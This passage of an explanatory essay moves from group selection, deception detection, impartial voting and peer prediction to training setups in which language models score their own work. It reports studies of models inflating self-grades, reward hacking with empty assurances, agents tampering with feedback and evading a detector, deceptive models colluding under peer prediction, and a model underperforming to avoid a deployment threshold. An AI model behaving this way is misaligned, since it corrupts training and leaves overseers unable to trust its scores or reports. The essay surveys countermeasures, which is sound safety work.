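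They do disagree about how often it matters in nature. Wilson cites a review by Charles Goodnight and Lori Stevens, which concluded that selection between groups had worked in every laboratory experiment. He also thinks that simple models underestimate how much groups differ. He and William Swenson filled pots with sterilised soil, added six grams of living soil from one thoroughly mixed batch to each, and grew plants in them. The pots started with nearly identical communities of microbes but soon diverged, and some grew mats of algae. Wilson and Swenson then started one line of new pots with soil from under the largest plants and another with soil from under the smallest. After several rounds, the two lines produced plants of different sizes.

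These experiments show that groups can differ in heritable ways even when they start out much the same. They don't show how often selection between groups is strong in the wild, because the experimenter decided which groups would reproduce. Muir and colleagues suggest that the conditions for it may be common, since giving group performance a little weight had a large effect in their calculations, but those calculations are based on caged quail. The dispute matters less to designers of selection signals than to field biologists, because designers can decide how to form the groups and how much weight to give their results.

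### When the whole group games the grader

Selecting whole cages removed the reward for pecking because a hen that killed her cage mates lowered the cage's score, and selection used only that score. It would not have removed the reward for a trick that raised the whole cage's score. For example, if a breeder counts eggs without weighing them, and hens can lay more eggs by making them smaller, hens that do so will be selected whether the breeder scores cages or individual hens. The eggs in Muir's experiment kept their weight, but scoring by cage did not guarantee this.

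The first term of the Price equation is positive for any heritable trait that correlates with a higher group score, whether or not the score reflects what the selector wants. In GenProg, for example, one variant deleted the target files, which gave every program in its generation a perfect score. If the researchers had scored whole populations, this would have been the best possible result for every member of that population.

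The controls that suppress selfish genes would not help much either. In Scott and West's model, a suppressor spreads because the distortion reduces the other genes' fitness more than suppression does. A trick that raises the whole group's score does not harm the other members, and a member that blocked it would lower its own group's chances of selection.

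## People judged by their peers

Unlike the hens in Muir's cages, people choose their companions, and their potential friends, spouses and business partners are judging them at the same time. Some researchers think this mutual selection helped make people trustworthy, although everyone has a reason to seem more trustworthy than they are.

### Choosing trustworthy partners

The economist Robert Frank made an influential case for this view in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). Suppose two people could start a business in which either could cheat without getting caught. Purely selfish partners would both cheat, and the business would fail. Someone who would feel too guilty to cheat passes up some easy gains, but can profit from such ventures if other people recognise the trait and look for it. Frank thought people recognise it through emotions that are hard to fake. As Collins explains in *Robert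 Frank’s Passions Within Reason*, the reasoning is that people would have stopped relying on emotions if they were easy to copy. Collins has doubts, because faking emotion seems fairly easy and many psychopaths appear trustworthy.

Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, raise the problem that a mutation letting cheats display the same emotions as easily as honest people would eventually spread. One reply is that a single emotion causes both the visible sign and the honest behaviour, so the sign cannot easily evolve without the behaviour. Another possibility is an arms race between deceivers and sceptical judges, in which cooperation stays common and exploitation rare. Ross and Dumouchel (2004), in *Emotions as Strategic Signals*, reject Frank's game-theoretic model altogether and ask how much of his theory holds without it.

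Other accounts depend less on emotion and more on the freedom to leave. In early models of cooperation, individuals could not change partners, and their only defence against a cheat was to retaliate. *Biological trade and markets* contrasts these models with partner choice, in which individuals can switch to someone else. *Free to choose* describes Baumard, André and Sperber's theory that this option shaped human morality. On this account, people who take too much lose their partners, and people who put up with exploitation do worse than those who leave, so selection favours fair division.

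Partner choice can reward help that nobody returns. *Why humans might help strangers* points out that a helper may gain enough from attracting a productive partner later to make helping worthwhile. *Sexual Selection of Human Cooperative Behaviour* reports that among the Ache of Paraguay, hunters who share more food receive more in hard times. *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* describes a simulation in which individuals cut ties with low-reputation neighbours and form new ties. Free-riders ended up without partners, and cooperation settled at a high level.

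These accounts assume choosers can tell good partners from bad ones. *The Co-evolution of Honesty and Strategic Vigilance* says theorists have paid little attention to the choosers' side of the process, and argues that selection favours whatever convinces vigilant judges. If so, we should expect people to be honest roughly to the extent that others can check.

### Why a faker might fail

An informal argument from a discussion of AI alignment gives several reasons why good character might be so hard to fake. People of bad character sometimes fail even obvious tests of character, when the sensible strategy would be to act as a good person would. Paul Graham, a founder of the startup investor Y Combinator, says that his wife and co-founder Jessica Livingston sees through almost any faker immediately, at a stage when a startup often has no product or sales figures to judge.

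Some behaviour comes more easily to honest people. They can explain their decisions freely because true details are consistent with each other, whereas a liar has to keep track of every detail they invent. They can also admit to faults that nobody would have discovered, praise others when it brings no advantage, and talk through a painful conflict without rehearsal. Someone who has never felt guilt may handle such a conversation badly because they have no experience of the feeling to draw on. A skilled manipulator can fake any one of these signals, so a judge should give more weight to qualities that show up consistently.

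Second, people cannot redesign their own minds. A strong appetite for reward and little fear of punishment may help a manipulator, but they cannot switch these traits off for an interview. People who deceive themselves lie more convincingly, but they cannot simply undo the self-deception afterwards. Evolution is similarly limited because a single mutation cannot change many parts of a mind at once without damaging it.

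Mixed strategies may therefore do badly. If honesty and deceit each work best with a different temperament, a person with a temperament between the two would be mediocre at both. Selection would push people towards one or the other, and deceivers would specialise in situations where people are bad at detecting them. For example, someone who moves from one shallow relationship to the next gives nobody long to judge them.

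Finally, human deceivers evolved among people of similar intelligence, who got better at spotting deception as deceivers got better at it. A deceiver can fool an incompetent or hurried judge, but may not be able to learn to act exactly as an honest person would.

The author calls this argument armchair psychology and, worse, armchair evolutionary psychology, and also warns that greater ability makes everything easier to fake. A person who learned faster and had more control over their own mind could close the gap that gives deceivers away.

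### How well people detect deceivers

Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled results for 24,483 judges from 206 documents in *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006). The judges had to tell lies from truths in real time, without training or special aids. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. They recognised 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths.

With this accuracy, an accusation is very weak evidence of a lie. Suppose 100 of 1,000 statements are lies. The judges would call 47 of the lies and 351 of the truths deceptive, so only 12% of their accusations would be correct, compared with 10% if they picked statements at random.

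There is also little evidence of exceptional judges like Livingston. Science News' *Lie defectives* reports a later analysis by Bond and DePaulo, in which individual scores clustered near the average. The best score was about 75%, no higher than the luckiest of the same number of guessers would have reached. Aamodt and Custer (2006), in *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?*, combined 108 studies and found that police officers, detectives, judges and psychologists were no better than other people at detecting lies.

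*Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) suggests that judges may rely on the wrong signs, or that liars may give few useful ones. The second possibility probably explains much of the failure. Of the 158 possible signs of deception that researchers have examined, most had no connection with lying, and the others generally had only a weak one.

Most of this research concerns single statements, but someone choosing a partner wants to predict what that person will do. Psychologists study this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. *We can see inside* (Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, 2016) combined six studies in which students talked for 10 to 30 minutes, knowing that they would then play the game and that a defector would gain by seeming cooperative. The odds that a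 student predicted cooperation were 2.19 times as high for partners who went on to cooperate as for partners who defected (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 3.57). If half the partners cooperated and students predicted cooperation half the time, about 60% of predictions would be correct. One of the six studies found no ability to predict whether partners would cooperate.

People seem to do worse when they don't know what they are judging. Manson and colleagues had 105 students chat in groups of three for ten minutes and then play the game without warning. The students predicted one another's choices no better than chance, and observers of the same person did not agree.

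Appearance helps only a little in judging whether someone is trustworthy. *Accuracy in Facial Trustworthiness Impressions* (Foo, Sutherland and colleagues, 2022) found a correlation of 0.14 between how trustworthy people looked and how trustworthy they were, and called the accuracy "unlikely to be of practical utility". *The role of facial cues in signalling cooperativeness is limited and nuanced* (Lohse, Sanchez-Pages and Turiegano, 2024) reached a similar conclusion about cooperativeness.

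Past behaviour is more informative than first impressions. Schniter and Shields (2024), in *Better-than-chance prediction of cooperative behaviour from first and second impressions*, asked 422 raters to predict the choices of 94 players in a repeated game. Raters who saw a photograph or a short video did no better than raters who knew only whether the player was male or female. After learning what each player and their partner had done in the first round, all groups predicted the second round more accurately.

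Knowing someone may not be enough to predict their choices. A few of the students in the studies that Sparks and colleagues combined already knew each other. In one study these students predicted every choice correctly, but in another they did no better than chance.

There is much less evidence on whether manipulative people prosper by moving among poor judges. In the experiment by Manson and colleagues, students who scored higher for callousness and manipulation defected selectively, more often against people who had interrupted them a lot or with whom they had found nothing in common. This fits a strategy of cheating partners who seem worth little, but it does not show that manipulators look for poor judges or do well by moving on.

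Cheaters could avoid being found out by moving on to new partners. Someone who cheats in a tenth of their dealings has an 88% chance of cheating a regular partner at least once in twenty dealings. If they deal once with each of twenty strangers instead, each stranger has only a 10% chance of seeing them cheat. To match the regular partner's chance of finding out, the strangers would have to tell each other how they were treated.

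### Votes that cannot help the voter

Candidates competing for a prize have a further reason to misjudge one another. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026), a paper on scientific peer review, notes that applicants who review one another have a reason to rank their competitors low. In *Impartial Selection with Predictions*, Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm (2025) give an older example from ancient Athens, where citizens could vote to expel one of their number. Someone who feared expulsion had a reason to vote for whoever else was likely to get many votes, whether or not that person deserved it. Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm expect the same problem with a proposal to have AI systems vote on which of them are misaligned and must be destroyed.

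A selection rule is impartial if no one's vote affects their own chance of selection. Alon and colleagues proposed one such rule, the partition method, which makes each person either a voter or a candidate by coin toss. The candidate with the most nominations from the voters wins. If everyone lands in the same group, or candidates tie, the method picks at random. Voters cannot win and candidates' votes do not count, so nobody can help themselves by voting dishonestly.

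Suppose Ben, Cara and Dan all nominate Ann for a prize, and Ann nominates Ben. Ann ought to win, but half the time the coin makes her a voter. Over the 16 equally likely ways to split the group, the chances are:

| Person | Nominations | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 3 | 47% |
| Ben | 1 | 28% |
| Cara | 0 | 12.5% |
| Dan | 0 | 12.5% |

The winner has 1.69 nominations on average, or 56% of Ann's three. *Optimal Impartial Selection* (Fischer and Klimm, 2013) calculates how bad this loss can get. With the partition method, the winner always has, on average, at least a quarter as many nominations as the most popular person. The guarantee rises to three-eighths if the most popular person has two or three nominations, and to 44% if they have ten.

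No impartial rule can guarantee a winner with more than half as many nominations, on average, as the most-nominated person. Suppose there are only two people, Ann and Ben, who nominate each other. A rule that treats them alike gives each at most an even chance of winning. If Ben withdraws his nomination of Ann, he becomes the only nominee and ought to win for certain. But under an impartial rule his own vote can't affect his chance, so it stays at one half or less. Fischer and Klimm reach this limit with a method that considers people one at a time in random order, so that more of the votes count.

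Less is lost when there are many winners, because random methods can then get close to the best possible total. An outside prediction of who will get the most nominations also helps. When everyone nominates exactly one person, Cembrano and colleagues' method puts the predicted winner last in the random order, so that everyone else's votes for that person count. It always selects a top nominee when the prediction is right. When the prediction is wrong, the person it selects has, on average, at least half as many nominations as a top nominee.

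Impartiality does not prevent people from trading votes. If Cara and Dan stop nominating Ann and nominate each other instead, everyone in the example has one nomination and a 25% chance. Cara's and Dan's chances double, and Ann's falls by almost half. Cara and Dan each gain only from the other's vote, which impartiality allows.

An impartial rule also gives voters no reason to take care, since their votes cannot change their own results. Fischer and Klimm describe a pilot scheme in which the US National Science Foundation deliberately gave up impartiality to try to give reviewers such a reason. Applicants reviewed one another's proposals, and an applicant's own chance of funding depended partly on how well their reviews agreed with other people's. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* cites an analysis by Naghizadeh and Liu, who argued that the scheme favoured uncontroversial proposals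 and that even two colluding applicants could do significant harm.

### Paying for reports that predict other reports

Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, is a more careful way to reward judges when nobody can check their answers. The method rewards a judge's report according to how much that report helps to predict another judge's, rather than whether the two agree.

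Suppose half of all restaurants are good, and each of two reviewers independently forms the right opinion 80% of the time. If one honestly reports "good", the chance that the other's honest opinion is also "good" rises from 50% to 68%. The organiser can pay the first reviewer the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the new probability and the old one. This is log₂(0.68/0.5), or 0.44, if the reports match, and log₂(0.32/0.5), or −0.64, if they do not. The average payments are:

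| What the reviewers do | Average payment |
|---|---|
| Both report honestly | 0.10 |
| One reverses their opinion, the other is honest | −0.30 for the liar |
| Both reverse their opinions | 0.10 |
| Both always report "good" | 0.44 |

A reviewer who expects the other reviewer to be honest earns the most by being honest too. But two reviewers who agree to praise every restaurant earn over four times as much as two honest ones, and neither would gain by breaking the agreement. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) gives a payment rule under which honesty pays more than any other symmetric arrangement, except those in which everyone relabels their opinions in the same way, such as by swapping "good" and "bad". It also proves that no rule in a large class can make honesty pay strictly more than all of these relabellings.

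People also do not always respond to the payments as the theory predicts. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) reports that participants in a laboratory experiment were more truthful when paid a fixed fee than when paid by peer prediction. The experimenters told them the payments but not that honesty was a good strategy, so clearer instructions might have helped.

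*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies the method to language models. Several models answer a question, and a separate model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one model's answer before and after seeing another's. The model whose answer the expert saw is scored by the rise in the logarithm of that probability. Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models share the same prior beliefs, none gains by deceiving while the others are honest, and no other stable arrangement gives them higher scores than honesty. If their beliefs differ, an approximate version of this result requires a large and varied pool of participants and experts.

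In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. Training it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores then restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert model used to score the answers was about a sixtieth of its size. The expert was too weak to judge the answers well by itself, but scoring them only required identifying which answers helped it predict the others.

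A stronger expert can produce worse scores. In one test, the correlation between scores and correctness was 0.19 with an expert of 0.5 billion parameters but −0.16 with one of 7 billion. Asking the larger model to grade the answers directly gave 0.24. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert relies more on the answers it sees, which makes it easier to tell helpful answers from misleading ones.

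Collusion remains a problem here too. With four participants and the 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive models scored worse than honest ones when one of the four was deceptive, but better when two or three were. Results were better with a much smaller expert, though mixed when three of the four were deceptive. The theorems cover only models that deceive on their own.

### What peer judgement needs

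A judge needs ability comparable to a faker's to detect the faking, because a sufficiently able faker can reproduce everything the judge knows to look for. Peer prediction allows a weaker grader, but it still depends on other participants who answer honestly and independently and know enough to make a false answer stand out.

Judges also need repeated contact, or reliable reports from people who have had it. Strangers are only slightly better than chance at detecting lies and predicting cooperation, but their predictions improve after they observe even one round of behaviour. These experiments do not test whether a manipulator can keep up an act for years, which is the main concern of the argument about human character.

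Judges have more reason to use what they know when a bad choice would hurt them. Someone who picks a dishonest business partner is harmed by the mistake, while a voter who backs an undeserving prizewinner usually isn't. But a stake in the result only helps if the judge benefits from judging well, and a rival for the same prize benefits from underrating the other candidates.

This is why judges should have no say over their own scores. The partition method removes that influence, along with most of the judges' reasons to care. Fischer and Klimm suggest combining impartial selection with peer prediction, so that judges earn a separate reward for informative reports. This could make honest effort worthwhile for each judge acting alone, but Cara and Dan could still agree to nominate each other if they valued the prize more than the reward.

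## Training experiments in which a model scores itself

A model that grades its own work can influence its own result, which impartial selection rules prevent voters from doing. Developers often accept this because human grading is slow and expensive, and no program can check whether an essay is good. A language model can grade its own answers at very little cost, and many training methods now use these grades.

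When an outside grader scores a model's answers, the model's only honest way to raise its reward is to submit a better answer. A model that grades its own answers can also raise its reward by inflating the grades. Random variation is enough for training to produce this behavior. Suppose the grade is the reward, and the model's grades vary a little at random. Attempts with generous grades receive more reward, so training makes generous grades more common, regardless of the quality of the answers.

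Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, call this wireheading, after experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains' pleasure centres stimulated themselves compulsively. Their lemma assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that manipulating the reward is possible in every situation and always earns 1, and that honest work earns at most *r* < 1 on average. A reward one step later is worth γ times as much as a reward now, where 0 ≤ γ < 1. They prove that manipulating is then worth at least 1 − *r* more than working, in every situation and for every such γ.

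Manipulating at every step earns 1 + γ + γ² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − γ), and no policy can earn more. Working for one step earns at most *r* now and at most γ/(1 − γ) afterwards, so manipulating earns at least 1 − *r* more. If *r* is 0.6 and γ is 0.9, manipulating at every step earns 10, working for one step and then behaving optimally earns at most 9.6, and working at every step earns at most 6. If γ is 0.99, the first two figures are 100 and 99.6. The gap between them doesn't depend on the discount factor γ, because working now doesn't lead to anything better later.

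The lemma identifies the best policy but doesn't show which policy training will find. The advantage of inflating grades shrinks as *r* approaches 1, so a model that already answers nearly everything correctly gains little from it. A model that gives itself full marks can still write its best answer, but a bad answer would score just as high, so the reward no longer selects for good ones.

### Two small models grade their own work

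Africa and Ting tested the prediction on two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have 8 and 7 billion parameters. The models had to classify film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise news articles in one sentence. The external grade for a summary was ROUGE, which measures how far its wording overlaps with a reference summary. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples, under one of three conditions:

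| Condition | Model grades itself | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | External grade |
| Honest | Yes | External grade |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

On summaries, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade condition climbed to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the control condition, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average self-grade minus the average accuracy. On summaries, inflation was about 0.92 when the self-grade set the reward and 0.55 when it did not. On film reviews, inflation was about 0.20 when the self-grade set the reward. When the self-grade did not set the reward, inflation on film reviews and arithmetic was close to zero or negative.

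The Honest and Selfgrade conditions used the same prompts, so the gap of 0.37 on summaries comes from the link between grade and reward. Some of it may reflect worse summaries rather than higher grades, since a fall in accuracy also widens the gap. The 0.55 is harder to interpret because a good summary can use quite different words from the reference, so a model that grades it well above its ROUGE score isn't necessarily wrong. Africa and Ting treat the 0.55 as ordinary overconfidence.

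Grade inflation was worst on summaries, the most ambiguous task. This fits the lemma, because honest work earned the least reward there. Mistral inflated its grades on arithmetic but still got 75% of the answers right.

The experiment covers two small models, three short tasks and the simplest kind of manipulation. Africa and Ting think larger models might refrain from manipulating their grades, or might do it more subtly. They also warn that cutting the link between grades and reward may not be enough, because a model that understands its situation could still inflate its grades, knowing that people will use them to decide whether to deploy it.

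A model's scores for its own work can also become inflated without any training. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 as both author and judge of college application essays. The judge scored an essay and gave advice, the author rewrote it, and they repeated this five times. The judge's scores rose and then levelled off at a high value. Scores from human graders using the same instructions improved much less and fell in the last round.

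A fresh copy of the judge that saw one essay at a time gave scores close to those of human graders. The inflation therefore came from the repeated exchange, not simply from using a model as judge. It also depended on author and judge seeing the same history. When one saw three earlier rounds and the other saw one, the gap between judge and human scores was no longer statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suspect that a shared history leads both roles to misread the instructions in the same way. GPT-4 showed a weaker effect, and human graders did prefer its later essays.

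### When a model's own verdicts help

Some models have improved a great deal by training on their own judgement. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters on grade-school maths problems. After each solution, they asked the same model "Is the answer correct?" and used the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes" as the reward. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did when they trained the model on the true answers.

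Africa and Ting reinforced the grade along with the answer, so their models could game the signal in the most direct way, by learning to write a high grade. Rentschler and Roberts prevented this by reinforcing only the solution, so the model had to write something that would lead it to answer "Yes". At first, correct solutions were the easiest way to do that.

With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled with empty assurances that logic allowed no other answer, or repeated the final answer many times. Adding three other models as judges made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse, because most of them also gave high scores to the same empty phrases.

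Showing the judge the true answer in 10% of the problems kept accuracy stable, and showing it in 1% prevented most of the decline. So few checks may have worked partly because the reward is the logarithm of the probability the judge gives to "Yes". If the true answer shows the judge that a response is wrong, and the judge gives "Yes" a probability of one in 100,000, the reward is −11.5. Receiving that reward in 1% of cases lowers the average reward by 0.115, slightly more than a model gains by raising the probability of "Yes" from 90% to 100%.

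Other methods base the reward on a model's confidence or on agreement among its answers. In majority voting, the model answers a question several times, and each answer that matches the most common one earns a reward. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) proves that the majority answer's probability converges to 1 if that answer stays the same and every update raises its probability. For example, if the most common answer starts at 40% and each round of training doubles its odds, its probability rises to 57%, then 73%, then 84%, whether or not the answer is correct.

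He et al. compared five such rewards. All five improved accuracy at first and then reduced it, though in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole text led to very short answers, since every extra word lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty led to repetition. Even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 training steps. When they trained a model separately on each of 25 problems, its preferred answer switched between right and wrong in only three cases. In the other 22, the model mostly became more confident in the answer it already preferred.

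The model collapsed when trained on 512 or more problems, but not when trained on 128 or fewer. In one run with 32 problems, it improved on other maths tests even though nearly all the majority answers were wrong. He and colleagues think that training on so few problems changes the model too little to damage its general reasoning. The gain suggests that strengthening the model's existing preferences can help on problems where it already favours the correct answer.

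Self-checking worked for longer when checking was much easier than solving. In the Countdown task, a model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, which is hard to find but can be checked with simple arithmetic. The accuracy of the model's verdicts dropped at around step 200, as the model apparently began to exploit its own checking, and then recovered to over 50%, while true performance kept rising. The method depended on how well the model followed instructions. A base model succeeded with only one of two wordings of the checking prompt, but an instruction-trained version succeeded with both.

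A model can also write its own marking scheme, or rubric. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) warns that the model could write a few trivial criteria and meet them all, so it pairs each self-written rubric with a reference rubric. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports that story-writing models trained directly on self-verification inserted stray non-English characters into their stories.

Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, found a way to make self-written rubrics useful. Their agent, also a model with 4 billion parameters, splits a task into subtasks and hands each to a copy of itself. Before the copy starts, the parent writes weighted success criteria, which nobody can change afterwards. The same model applies them to the result, and the score becomes the copy's reward.

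Training the model to write rubrics that earned high scores would have invited inflation, because the same parameters write the rubric and do the work. Lyu and colleagues instead had copies attempt the same subtask several times and used an outside check to find out which attempts succeeded. They rewarded rubrics that ranked successes above failures. On a set of text games, the results were:

| Reward for subtasks | Tasks solved | Calls to the outside judge |
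|---|---|---|
| Outside judge's verdict | 51.9% | 148,000 |
| Untrained self-written rubrics | 51.1% | 0 |
| Trained self-written rubrics | 60.3% | 44,000 |

A further reward for splitting tasks well raised the last figure to 65.1%. On a crafting game where a program could check each subtask, trained rubrics reached 74.8%, compared with 73.1% for rubrics that a much stronger outside model wrote and applied, a difference about the size of the variation between runs. Rewarding rubrics for spreading scores widely, as well as for ranking attempts correctly, lowered the result to 65.8%, because a rubric can give attempts very different scores and still rank the worse ones higher. Lyu and colleagues tested only one model on two artificial benchmarks, but their results show that a model's own scores can be worth training on if something outside the model keeps them accurate.

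Self-play, in which a model sets tasks for itself and then solves them, also depends on outside checks. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) combined self-play with checkable rewards and beat the stronger of two earlier self-play methods by 18.7 percentage points on simulated household tasks and 7.2 points on science tasks. The method also helped as preparation for ordinary training on human-written tasks. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) finds that self-play work is concentrated in fields like maths and programming, where a program can check the answer. According to *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026), self-play shifts the need for human curation to whatever supplies the check.

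A common safeguard is to base part of the reward on something persuasion cannot affect. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained a model to predict how software would respond to an agent's actions, and the model could raise a judge's score by inserting praise for itself into its predictions. Part of the reward therefore came from fixed rules that gave such praise no credit. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues cite evidence that rewards generated entirely by the model often fail to produce a reliable internal judge.

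### Separating a score from the action it rewards

An older remedy allows the system to interfere with its feedback but removes the benefit of doing so. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that draws two actions independently from the same policy at each step. The agent carries out one and asks a supervisor for feedback on the other. Training then makes only the action that received feedback more or less likely.

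Suppose an agent can either work, which the supervisor scores at 1, or tamper, which the supervisor scores at 0 but which adds 10 to the score the agent receives. In ordinary training, the agent receives 1 for working and 10 for tampering. In decoupled approval, the agent asks the supervisor about an action chosen independently of the one it carries out. If it tampers with probability *p*, it receives an average score of 1 + 10*p* when it asks about working and 10*p* when it asks about tampering. Working scores 1 higher for any *p* because tampering raises both averages equally.

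Uesato and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples in a simulated 3D world. The distance between two blocks records the agent's feedback, and the agent can change that record by pushing them.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary method plus a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
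| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback the agent could not touch | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from approval itself. The supervisor's score for each action already accounts for its long-term effects, so the agent has no reason to plan for a later chance to tamper. Decoupling then cut tampering from 18% to 6%, the same rate as an agent that could gain nothing by moving the blocks. The detector had worked well on an earlier agent, but an agent trained against it learned to nudge each block a little at a time.

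The guarantee requires tampering to raise every score by the same amount. It fails for what Uesato and colleagues call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the score only for questions about those same actions. Suppose tampering in the example adds 10 only when the question is about tampering. A question about tampering still scores 10*p* on average, but a question about working scores just 1, so tampering scores higher once *p* exceeds 0.1. The method might therefore still work if such actions start out rare. It also needs a supervisor who can judge an action without seeing its result. The experiments used a trained network as the supervisor, and people may find the task harder.

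### Keeping the task-writer away from the grader

Models that produce training tasks in bulk often have to write the grading programs too. In *CUA-GYM*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used models to produce both for agents that operate ordinary software. Each task needs an instruction, a starting state and a grading program. If a single agent prepares the correct final state and writes the grading program, the program tends to check for the steps that agent happened to use instead of whether the task was completed.

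They therefore divided the work between two agents. One builds the starting state and a finished example. The other writes the scoring program from the instruction and the two states, without access to the scripts that produced them. A third agent has both revise their work until the program distinguishes the unfinished state from the finished one. A panel of models then votes on each task, and another agent attempts it to check that it is solvable and that the score matches whether the attempt succeeded.

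The pipeline produced 32,112 tasks. Training on about a third of them raised a 35-billion-parameter model's success rate on a standard test of computer use from 54.5% to 62.1%, and a 397-billion-parameter model's from 62.2% to 72.6%. The models also improved on a separate test of web browsing, by 3.7 and 2.0 points respectively. These gains show that the tasks are useful for training, but the barrier was only one part of the pipeline, and training also included examples from a stronger model. The barrier also can't help when both agents misunderstand the instruction in the same way.

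### Graders that learn alongside the model

A fixed grader becomes less reliable as training moves the model's answers away from the kind the grader was trained on. One response is to keep training the grader on the model's latest behaviour. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes an adversarial version, in which training alternates between raising the model's score and adapting the grader to the model's current ways of gaming it.

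*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to reduce reward hacking without retraining the reward model. At intervals, a language model reads recent attempts, looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to favour, and writes penalties for them. A judge applies these penalties to every later attempt. In experiments on clinical counselling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone kept raising the reward score but eventually lowered results on outside tests. The bad habits spread to most responses and even into the trained model's written reasoning, which the reward model did not score. With the penalties, training could continue for longer and ended with better results on the outside tests.

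The penalties still helped after Baldo and colleagues retrained the reward model on the habits they had found. This suggests that fixing known faults does not prevent new ones.

An adaptive grader has no outside source of truth unless someone supplies one. When one network generates fake photographs and another learns to detect them, the detector can learn from real photographs, but a grader of open-ended work may have no equivalent. It can become so strict that it rejects good answers, or it can start to miss the same errors the model misses. In the second case, the grader's scores and the model's reward would both look excellent despite these errors.

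### Paying separately for an honest report

OpenAI has tried asking a model to write a "confession", a report on its own behaviour, after it finishes a task (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*). A judge rewards the confession only for honesty, and the model keeps its reward for the task even if it confesses to cheating.

The judge of a confession can make mistakes, just like the judge of the original task, but Barak and colleagues argue that honesty is still likely to be the easier way to earn the reward. If a coding problem is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50% chance, cheating earns more reward on average. Denying the trick afterwards might also fool the judge half the time, but the model can instead point to the line of code that contains it. If the judge accepts that evidence more than half the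 time, confessing earns more reward on average than lying. One specific admission is also easier to check than a whole program that might contain many faults.

In one experiment, the model had to write text with a set number of words in each sentence, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to put the required number in brackets after each sentence, even when it was wrong. During training, the judge got worse at spotting failures in the task. But the model learned to admit those failures in its confessions nearly every time, although the same weak judge graded the confessions.

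In later tests on other kinds of bad behaviour, training made the model more likely to admit that it had failed an objective, instead of saying it was unsure. An exception was a test in which the model could underperform on purpose to avoid a threshold that would prevent its deployment. The trained model often admitted giving wrong answers in that test but didn't say why. Barak and colleagues also found that models more often fail to confess when they are confused than when they have cheated on purpose, and a model can't confess to a fault it doesn't recognise.

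A commenter in the online discussion *being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* objects that random errors in the judge are much less of a problem than consistent ones. If a judge makes random mistakes 20% of the time, honest reports earn the reward 80% of the time and lies 20%. But if it always accepts a confident denial of a particular trick, denying that trick earns the reward every time. The experiment on word counts is encouraging because its judge had a consistent weakness, but that weakness was in counting, which the judge didn't need to do to accept an admission.

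The two rewards also have to stay separate during training. If the reward for confessing also reinforced the original answer, a model could learn to cheat in obvious ways to have something easy to confess. Whether a confession is honest also depends on the instructions before it. In an informal replication, confessions stayed honest under moderate pressure to hide failures, but when instructed to claim full compliance regardless of the truth, the model confessed only about 3% of its failures.

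### Appeals, stated probabilities and random audits

A speculative proposal from August 2026 combines confessions with several other checks. Some training tasks are impossible, for instance because a necessary file is missing, and cheating is then the only way to earn any reward. The proposal would therefore let the model appeal against the task or a faulty grader. Each appeal would have to include checkable evidence, such as a listing of the folder where the file should be, and the model's estimate of its chance of success.

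Without some penalty for bad appeals, a model might appeal whenever a task was difficult. The proposal therefore uses a proper scoring rule to reward the model's stated probability that its appeal will succeed. Under such a rule, a model gets the best expected score by stating its real belief. The Brier score, for example, penalizes the model by the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the appeal succeeds and 0 if it fails. A model that believes its appeal has a 70% chance expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21, if it states 0.7, and 0.30 if it claims certainty. A penalty equal to the absolute difference would not be proper, since the expected penalty would be 0.42 for stating 0.7 and only 0.30 for claiming certainty.

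This penalty applies only when a model appeals, so a model might avoid it by not reporting real faults. To counter this, the training procedure would sometimes require the model to state a probability at a random moment, and would include some tasks that the designers know are impossible.

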